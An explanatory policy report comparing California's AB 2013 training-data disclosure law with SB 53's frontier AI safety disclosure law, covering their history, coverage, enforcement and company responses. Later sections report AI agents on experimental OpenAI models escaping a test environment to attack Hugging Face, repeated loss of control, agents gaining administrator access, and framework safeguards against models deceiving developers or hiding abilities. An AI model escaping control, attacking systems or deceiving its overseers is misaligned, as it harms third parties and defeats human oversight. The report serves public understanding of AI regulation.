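# California's AB 2013 and SB 53: training data disclosure and frontier AI safety disclosure compared

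## How California came to have both laws, and which developers each covers

AB 2013 and SB 53 are California laws that require developers of artificial intelligence to disclose information about their systems. Both have been in force since 1 January 2026. AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency law, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is the text, images, recordings and other material from which an AI system learns. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. "AB" means that a bill began in the Assembly, the lower house of California's legislature, and "SB" means that it began in the Senate.

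Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic assemblymember and former aerospace engineer, wrote AB 2013. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53. Both won seats in Congress in November 2026, Irwin in California's 26th district (Orozco, *Salud Carbajal wins reelection in 24th Congressional District*, 2026) and Wiener in the San Francisco seat of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026).

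### Irwin's bill

Irwin's bill dates from 31 January 2024, according to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Irwin presented it as a consumer measure. In a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's April hearing, she argued that companies were adopting AI faster than consumers were coming to trust it. She said documentation of the training data would let people decide whether to trust a system, compare it with its competitors, or compensate for its shortcomings.

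Irwin got the idea for the bill at a meeting of state legislators where a doctors' group discussed using AI to dispense medication, as she recounted in KQED's May 2024 profile, *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether such systems had a built-in bias, and Irwin compared this to a drug trial that had enrolled only white suburban men. According to the profile, TechNet, a technology lobbying group that had named Irwin its legislator of the year in 2017, opposed the bill, as did nearly every other major technology lobby. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer's choice of datasets is itself a trade secret, an argument that the AI company xAI later took to court.

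AB 2013 became narrower as it moved through the Legislature. The April version covered AI of every kind and would have required a description of each dataset, including sample values. By June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a "high-level summary" of the datasets had replaced those descriptions, and developers could give the number of data points in general ranges. An industry coalition that included TechNet asked the Legislature to limit the bill further, to high-risk systems, arguing that disclosure about low-risk systems would burden businesses and do little for the public.

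The Legislature, however, limited the final version to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video resembling its training data, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024). That limit excluded much of what supporters had in mind. The California Labor Federation had backed the bill because AI systems help decide whom to hire and how to rate employees, but software that only scores job applicants generates no content and so falls outside the law. The law also excludes a medical device that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, a use close to Irwin's own example.

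The Assembly had passed the broad version 56-8 in May, by KQED's count. In the last week of August, the Senate approved the narrow version 38-0 and the Assembly approved it 75-0, according to *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk*, an announcement by Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024.

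### A veto and a second attempt

The next day Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2024). The bill went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Irwin had supported it at an early stage, when she and seven other members of an Assembly committee voted for it on 18 June 2024, with none against (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). Newsom signed 17 other AI bills within a month, according to *AB 2013*, a note on the new act by the law firm Perkins Coie.

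After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". It also warned that evidence that AI models contribute to weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months since the draft.

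Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. At first, the bill mainly contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed that version 37-0 in May. In July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener added the disclosure requirements that now define the law and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The timing was also favourable because the US Senate had just voted 99-1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill.

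Wiener based his case for SB 53 on promises the industry had already made. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols. SB 53 would turn those commitments into law, so that companies that kept them would not be at a disadvantage to those that did not. The public would see how the largest developers handled the gravest risks, and the state would learn of serious incidents soon after they happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with similar findings: the major developers publish safety frameworks, but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

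The expanded version of SB 53 drew opposition that the earlier version had not. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a 59-7 vote in the Assembly on 12 September, and the Senate, which had been unanimous in May, agreed to the amended text 29-8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The official digest at the head of SB 53, written by the Legislature's lawyers, begins by summarizing existing law, starting with AB 2013's requirement to post documentation about training data. Lawmakers were therefore adding a second disclosure duty to an existing one, and a developer that meets the tests of both laws has to comply with both.

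### Whom AB 2013 covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by the public. The definition covers individuals, partnerships, corporations and state or local government agencies. It sets no minimum for revenue, users or computing power, so both Google and a city that fine-tunes a chatbot for its residents count as developers.

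The duty applies to generative systems released on or after 1 January 2022, whether free or paid. For systems already on offer, developers had until 1 January 2026 to post their documentation. Since then, they have had to post it before making each new system, or each substantial modification of an old one, publicly available to Californians. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. Retraining and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of data) both count.

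AB 2013 does not make clear whether a company that builds on another company's model must describe the data used to train the original model. The law requires documentation of the data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that the company need describe only the data it added. But that documentation must include a summary of the datasets "used in the development of" the system, which could cover the original model's data, and a small company may know almost nothing about that data. The narrower reading seems better, since the summary is part of the documentation that the opening words define.

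AB 2013 exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, which includes detecting intrusions and fraud; those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace; and those built for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. A general chatbot that also detects fraud is therefore not exempt, nor is a military system that its maker also sells to civilians.

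AB 2013 does not cover purely internal tools, because no member of the public uses them. The law also does not count a company's affiliates or a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. A hospital can therefore build a generative system for its own doctors without publishing anything about the training data.

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would take nearly four months to reach the threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

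A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has begun to. Computing power that the developer intends to use also counts, so a company can become a frontier developer early in a training run, long before it has a model to release. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). It must also not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess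 and reduce catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments for the new model.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to report to the state on models that nobody outside the company can use. Their frameworks must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must send OES a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. AB 2013 has no such requirement.

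### Four invented developers

The table applies both laws to four imaginary companies. The start-up has fine-tuned an openly available model on veterinary records and sells the result to Californian pet owners as a chatbot. The mid-sized developer has trained its own model with more than 10^26 operations, offers it to the public, and took in $200 million last year. The two large laboratories each have revenues in the billions. One runs a public chatbot on its frontier model, while the other has so far kept its only frontier model for its own researchers.

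| Duty | Start-up | Mid-sized developer | Large laboratory, public chatbot | Large laboratory, internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data documentation (AB 2013) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transparency report, basic facts (SB 53) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments summarised in that report (SB 53) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use risk summaries to OES (SB 53) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
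| Critical safety incident reports to OES (SB 53) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The start-up's column is based on the assumption that fine-tuning materially changed the model's performance, as it would have if the chatbot answers veterinary questions well. The start-up appears to fall outside SB 53 because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The open model underneath might itself have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the count includes that original run, but someone else paid for it and the start-up used only a small fraction of the total.

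The mid-sized developer's duties depend on its revenue. If a company with billions in sales bought a controlling stake in it, the two firms' revenues would count together, and the developer would have to provide a framework and risk summaries as well. Growth has the same effect after a delay, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose sales pass the threshold in the spring can keep publishing the shorter report until January.

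The laboratory with the internal model does not have to post training data documentation or write a transparency report, because it has not deployed anything. Outsiders can read its framework, which describes how the company handles frontier models in general. The laboratory sends information about this particular model to OES in confidence, and that information is exempt from California's public records law. When the laboratory releases the model, it moves one column to the left in the table, and it must post its training data documentation before the release.

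A model that a laboratory offers only to a few chosen customers is a less certain case than internal use or public release. SB 53 treats this as deployment, since it covers giving any third party access unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. AB 2013's coverage depends on whether the system is "publicly available", and a product that most Californians could not get even on request may well not be.

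Only the mid-sized developer and the laboratory with the chatbot have duties under both laws, and only the laboratory has all of them. Few real companies are in that position, because training a frontier model costs more than nearly any AI business can spend. In the July release, Senator Scott Wiener promised that the bill would affect only "a small number of well-resourced companies". The thousands of firms that adapt existing models for sale must comply with AB 2013 but not SB 53. The California Legislature meant to spare them, and wrote in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also warned that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

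## What AB 2013 makes developers say about training data

A developer must post its AB 2013 documentation on its own website before it releases a system or a substantial modification of one. It does not file the documentation with the state, and no official reviews it before release. Because the law counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, the documentation must also cover the data used to check a model and the examples used to adjust it.

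### The twelve topics

The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics for it.

AB 2013 requires developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets and to describe how the data serves the system's intended purpose. Since naming the sources is enough, a developer that lists the websites it copied does not have to work out who owns the text on them.

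The developer must give the number of data points, but can use general ranges, and estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law does not define a data point, so developers of language models count tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The developer must also describe the types of data. For a labelled dataset, this means the kinds of labels, such as the names of animals attached to photographs. For an unlabelled dataset, it means the general characteristics of the data.

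The developer must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent or are entirely in the public domain, and whether it bought or licensed the datasets. It must also state whether they include personal information, which California privacy law defines as information reasonably linkable to a person or household, including browsing history. Finally, it must state whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone.

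The developer must also state whether it cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why. It must say when the data was collected, whether collection is ongoing, and when it first used the datasets. Finally, it must state whether it used synthetic data, which is artificial data generated to resemble real data. Explaining why it needed synthetic data is optional.

Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", so a developer can address half the list with little more than a yes or no. The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June 2024 still required sample values, a description of any cleaning, and the dates when developers last used the datasets, but the final law requires none of these.

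### What the law leaves out

AB 2013 does not define "high-level". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the phrase in April 2024. It reasoned that each answer alone might not be a trade secret, but all the answers together could let a competitor infer exactly what a company had used. The amendment reduced the level of detail required. It also replaced "each dataset" with "the datasets", which let developers describe them all at once. The second change has probably mattered more, since the largest companies have described their datasets this way.

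The list of twelve topics is also open-ended, because the summary must include these twelve but is "not limited to" them. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that this left companies unsure what the state expected. Developers know which topics they must cover, but not in how much detail or what else they must disclose.

AB 2013 does not require developers to list individual works. *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), proposed by California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, aimed to fill that gap by letting copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they did not receive a list of the materials used. A European Parliament report goes further and calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

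AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from their disclosures. AB 2013 does not, so a company that wants to protect a trade secret has to describe its training data more vaguely.

The state has no official form for the summary either. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, warned in 2024 that without one the documents might be so technical that only engineers could use them. Instead, the large companies have published documents that anyone can read but that contain very little. Others have devised their own formats. The law firm Weil offered clients a questionnaire and a template in *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025), and the writing-software company QuillBot answers plain questions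 such as "How much data do you use?" in *AI Models and Training Data*.

### Enforcement

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and assigns no agency to enforce it. The Assembly committee expected it to be enforced under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices, which allows the state's attorney general to sue a company for breaking some other law. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, whereas fines for breaching transparency rules under the European Union's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The California penalty would be trivial for a large company if a court treated a missing document as a single violation, but not if it counted one violation for every Californian who used the product.

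Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. If an author was harmed when a company trained a model on their books, the harm came from the training rather than the failure to disclose it, so the author would do better to sue for copyright infringement. Shen and colleagues add that a frank summary could provide evidence for such a suit. A company may therefore decide that risking a weak penalty for disclosing too little is safer than helping copyright plaintiffs.

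The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025) lists a request from the state Justice Department, which the attorney general heads, for one position and $340,000 in 2025-26, falling to $329,000 a year afterwards. The money would come from a fund that holds penalties from earlier unfair competition cases and has a projected balance of $361.8 million.

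*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement as of January 2026. On 30 November, the newsletter Popular AI still described enforcement only as a possibility for developers (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

### What the companies have posted

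OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the topics one by one. The law firm Goodwin compared the two in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identifies a specific dataset. Tyler Johnston has since examined Anthropic's answers in detail in an article for the newsletter Model Republic, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* The table's entries for Anthropic draw on both accounts.

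| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Public web pages gathered by a crawler, third parties, labelling services, users who opted in |
| Size | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Type | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data |
| Intellectual property | May include copyrighted data; some public domain | May include others' intellectual property; some public domain |
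| Purchase or licence | Access through partnerships | Commercial arrangements with third parties |
| Personal information | May be present; company takes steps to reduce it | "Incidentally" present in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present | May be present |
| Cleaning | Unnamed techniques to improve performance and accuracy | Tools to obscure sensitive data, where appropriate |
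| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

According to OpenAI's column, the company trains on its users' conversations, material from business partners and the output of AI systems. The column omits the partners' names, the share of the data each source supplies, and how any of this differs between models. The single date of 2021 for first use is nearly meaningless for a company that is still collecting data and releasing models. Perhaps the most practical sentence is one the law does not require, a reminder that users can opt out of having their content used for training.

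Anthropic explains more, but Johnston found errors and gaps in its explanation. He thinks "billions of tokens" is too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million, and notes that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The figure does look far too small, but that comparison supports only the bottom of his range. For the data collection period, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found neither a collection period nor a date of first use.

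Johnston also noticed that Anthropic does not mention books. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and litigation later revealed that it had downloaded pirated collections, including Library Genesis. Neither scanning books nor downloading pirated copies fits easily under web crawling or commercial arrangements with third parties. Pangram, a detection program, classified the whole document as AI-generated, which bears on the question in Johnston's title. Using AI to write the document would not breach AB 2013, and the wrong number and missing dates would be faults whoever wrote it.

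Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube, as Shen and colleagues report. It is more direct than either rival about personal information, saying that some of its datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", where the others write "may". xAI has posted a document even though it is suing to block the law. Popular AI found that the document describes the data in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston judged it about as vague as OpenAI's.

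Shen and colleagues call Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three they examined, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. They conclude that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train models. Their assessment is qualitative. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) scores the summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. It gives more weight to questions about specific data sources than to generic ones, leaves out questions that do not apply to a given model, and converts the total into a percentage so that companies can be compared. Scoring California's disclosures this way would be harder because a scorer would first have to decide what counts as a complete answer.

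The EU's summaries also show that an official form can produce more specific disclosures. Google's statement for California covers the whole company, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), written for the EU, covers a single family of models, Gemini 3 Pro. In *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, xAI names its web crawler and lists licensed images and material from creators among its third-party data. Companies can still give vague answers, though. Where the form calls for a list of large public datasets, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has only a sentence about text, images, audio and video from the internet. Maynard compares the EU summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and finds that the questions about sources reveal real differences between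 companies, while the size bands often group very different models together.

### How much detail is enough

How useful a summary is depends on what the reader wants to find out. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but it would not tell her whether the drawing was used. Shen and colleagues argue that she would need a service for looking up whether a particular work was used, and no current policy requires one. To find out whether the data represents the population fairly, a reader would need a large random sample or the data itself. Even that would not show whether the finished system is biased, because developers can give under-represented groups more weight during training. A longer summary would not answer any of these questions, even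 though a worry about hidden bias gave Irwin the idea for AB 2013.

The companies reply with the trade secret objection that the California Chamber of Commerce raised against the bill. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports an example from xAI's complaint. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, the complaint argues, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. The law's defenders answer that it does not demand anything so specific. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, in Tech Policy Press, calls it a "run-of-the-mill transparency law" that requires only a description in general terms. On that view, the summaries set a minimum, and the Legislature chose to accept general answers.

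The "high-level" defence can excuse a company that writes "publicly available data" instead of naming a thousand websites. It less clearly excuses leaving out a date that the law lists, or answering "may include" when the question is whether the data does include something. Johnston makes this point about Anthropic's answer on aggregate consumer information, which leaves open whether the data contains any. He thinks the company should have checked and reported what it found. Google's plainer wording suggests that a company can do so without giving away a secret.

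A court or the attorney general could settle the question, but the state has a reason to leave it open for now. Sokhansanj observes that if the attorney general accepts documents as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, xAI will find it much harder to argue that complying means giving up trade secrets. Demanding more detail would strengthen xAI's case.

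## What SB 53 makes developers say about safety

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its frontier AI framework and transparency reports. The law also requires summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, which go only to the state, in confidence.

### What the public sees

SB 53 lists ten topics, and a large frontier developer must describe its approach to each in its framework. Four concern assessing models. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and checks models against them, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews the results before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it involves outside assessors.

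The developer must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves) from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must describe how it draws on national and international standards, when it updates the framework, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow it.

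SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these practices. The bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final committee hearing. A company could set its thresholds very high, or write that it seldom uses outside assessors, and still have a lawful framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

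A developer must publish the transparency report no later than it releases the model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would be on an ordinary product page, and a developer below the revenue threshold does not have to publish anything more. A large developer must also add risk summaries covering the results of its assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card can contain all of this, so companies that already published system cards did not need a new kind of document.

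Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for it later.

### What only the state sees

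An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. The September 2025 amendments instead require them to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), quarterly by default. OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved internal use. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report after an incident occurs. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

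Members of the public can report incidents too. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. OES and the attorney general may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed.

### What gives the documents force

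A large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. This ban, like the one on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The requirement to follow the framework has no such exception.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting, or punish them for it, if the employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone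 who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer on a product team who found something dangerous but legal might have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments, one of which removed contractors, for narrowing eligibility.

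Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum was $10 million before the September amendments. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, though a court could penalise several violations at once.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A mid-sized developer that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law without risking this penalty. The attorney general might still be able to sue it under the Unfair Competition Law, as with a breach of AB 2013.

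### A dispute over OpenAI's framework

Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks led to a public dispute within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

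OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement.

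Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. This last point seems right, because a duty to follow a framework does little to constrain a company that can explain after the fact what the framework meant. The dispute also gives other companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a specific promise is easier to break.

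The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident reporting rules faced a harder test in July. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

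The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Did the attack resemble it? | Words that exclude the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Not clearly | "results in death or bodily injury" |
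| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | In kind, but not in scale | "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars" |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes | "causing death or bodily injury" |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possibly | "deceptive techniques"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The attack fits both descriptions, but nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it, or property damage anywhere near $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. For most purposes, SB 53 therefore does not cover near misses.

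Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, and the state's conclusion about it is debatable. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in a test environment, but a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. The state would still have had to show that the agents' behaviour was deceptive and that it materially increased catastrophic risk. Escaping through a flaw in the test environment is not necessarily deceptive. The attorney general's complaint mentions another incident that may come closer to meeting the definition, in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

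The Legislature narrowed these definitions in the September 2025 amendments to meet industry objections, limiting certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. After the attack, Wiener said Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law, Pho reported. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge. His office still calls the state's framework "nation-leading", but he has since proposed to widen incident reporting.

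OpenAI also asked for changes to SB 53, calling on California in August to strengthen it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Lawsuits under older laws

Without an incident report, the state used its general investigative powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November Bonta announced a lawsuit. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did admit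 to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has yet tested these allegations. But if the figure of 80 is right, SB 53's reporting rules did little to inform the state about the problem that worried the law's drafters, who named both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in its opening findings.

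The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53. But some of the accusations resemble violations of SB 53, including the claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

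Four advocacy groups sued in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups ask only for an injunction. They cannot seek SB 53's penalty, which only the attorney general can pursue.

### The Carnegie assessment

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, assessed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November. They write that lawmakers face a dilemma because acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the state checks what they say.

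They call the law "a critical first step" but also want California to strengthen independent evaluation of models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI. They consider some basic questions unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

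Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the authors, co-led the working group that devised the "trust, but verify" approach and now works at Anthropic. Another author has since joined OES. Because the authors have these ties and favour the law's basic design, their view that too little incident information may reach the state is more telling.

SB 53 does not create a register of frameworks, so counting them means checking each company's website. OES's first annual report should be the first official account of incidents, but it may cover few if most escapes fall below the threshold.

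New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

### How California has responded

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

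Newsom started a broader review with an executive order in September 2026. The order convened experts and directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The first, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. The second, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

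As the governor's office describes them, these laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one, although CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement.

The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets each large developer write its own. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

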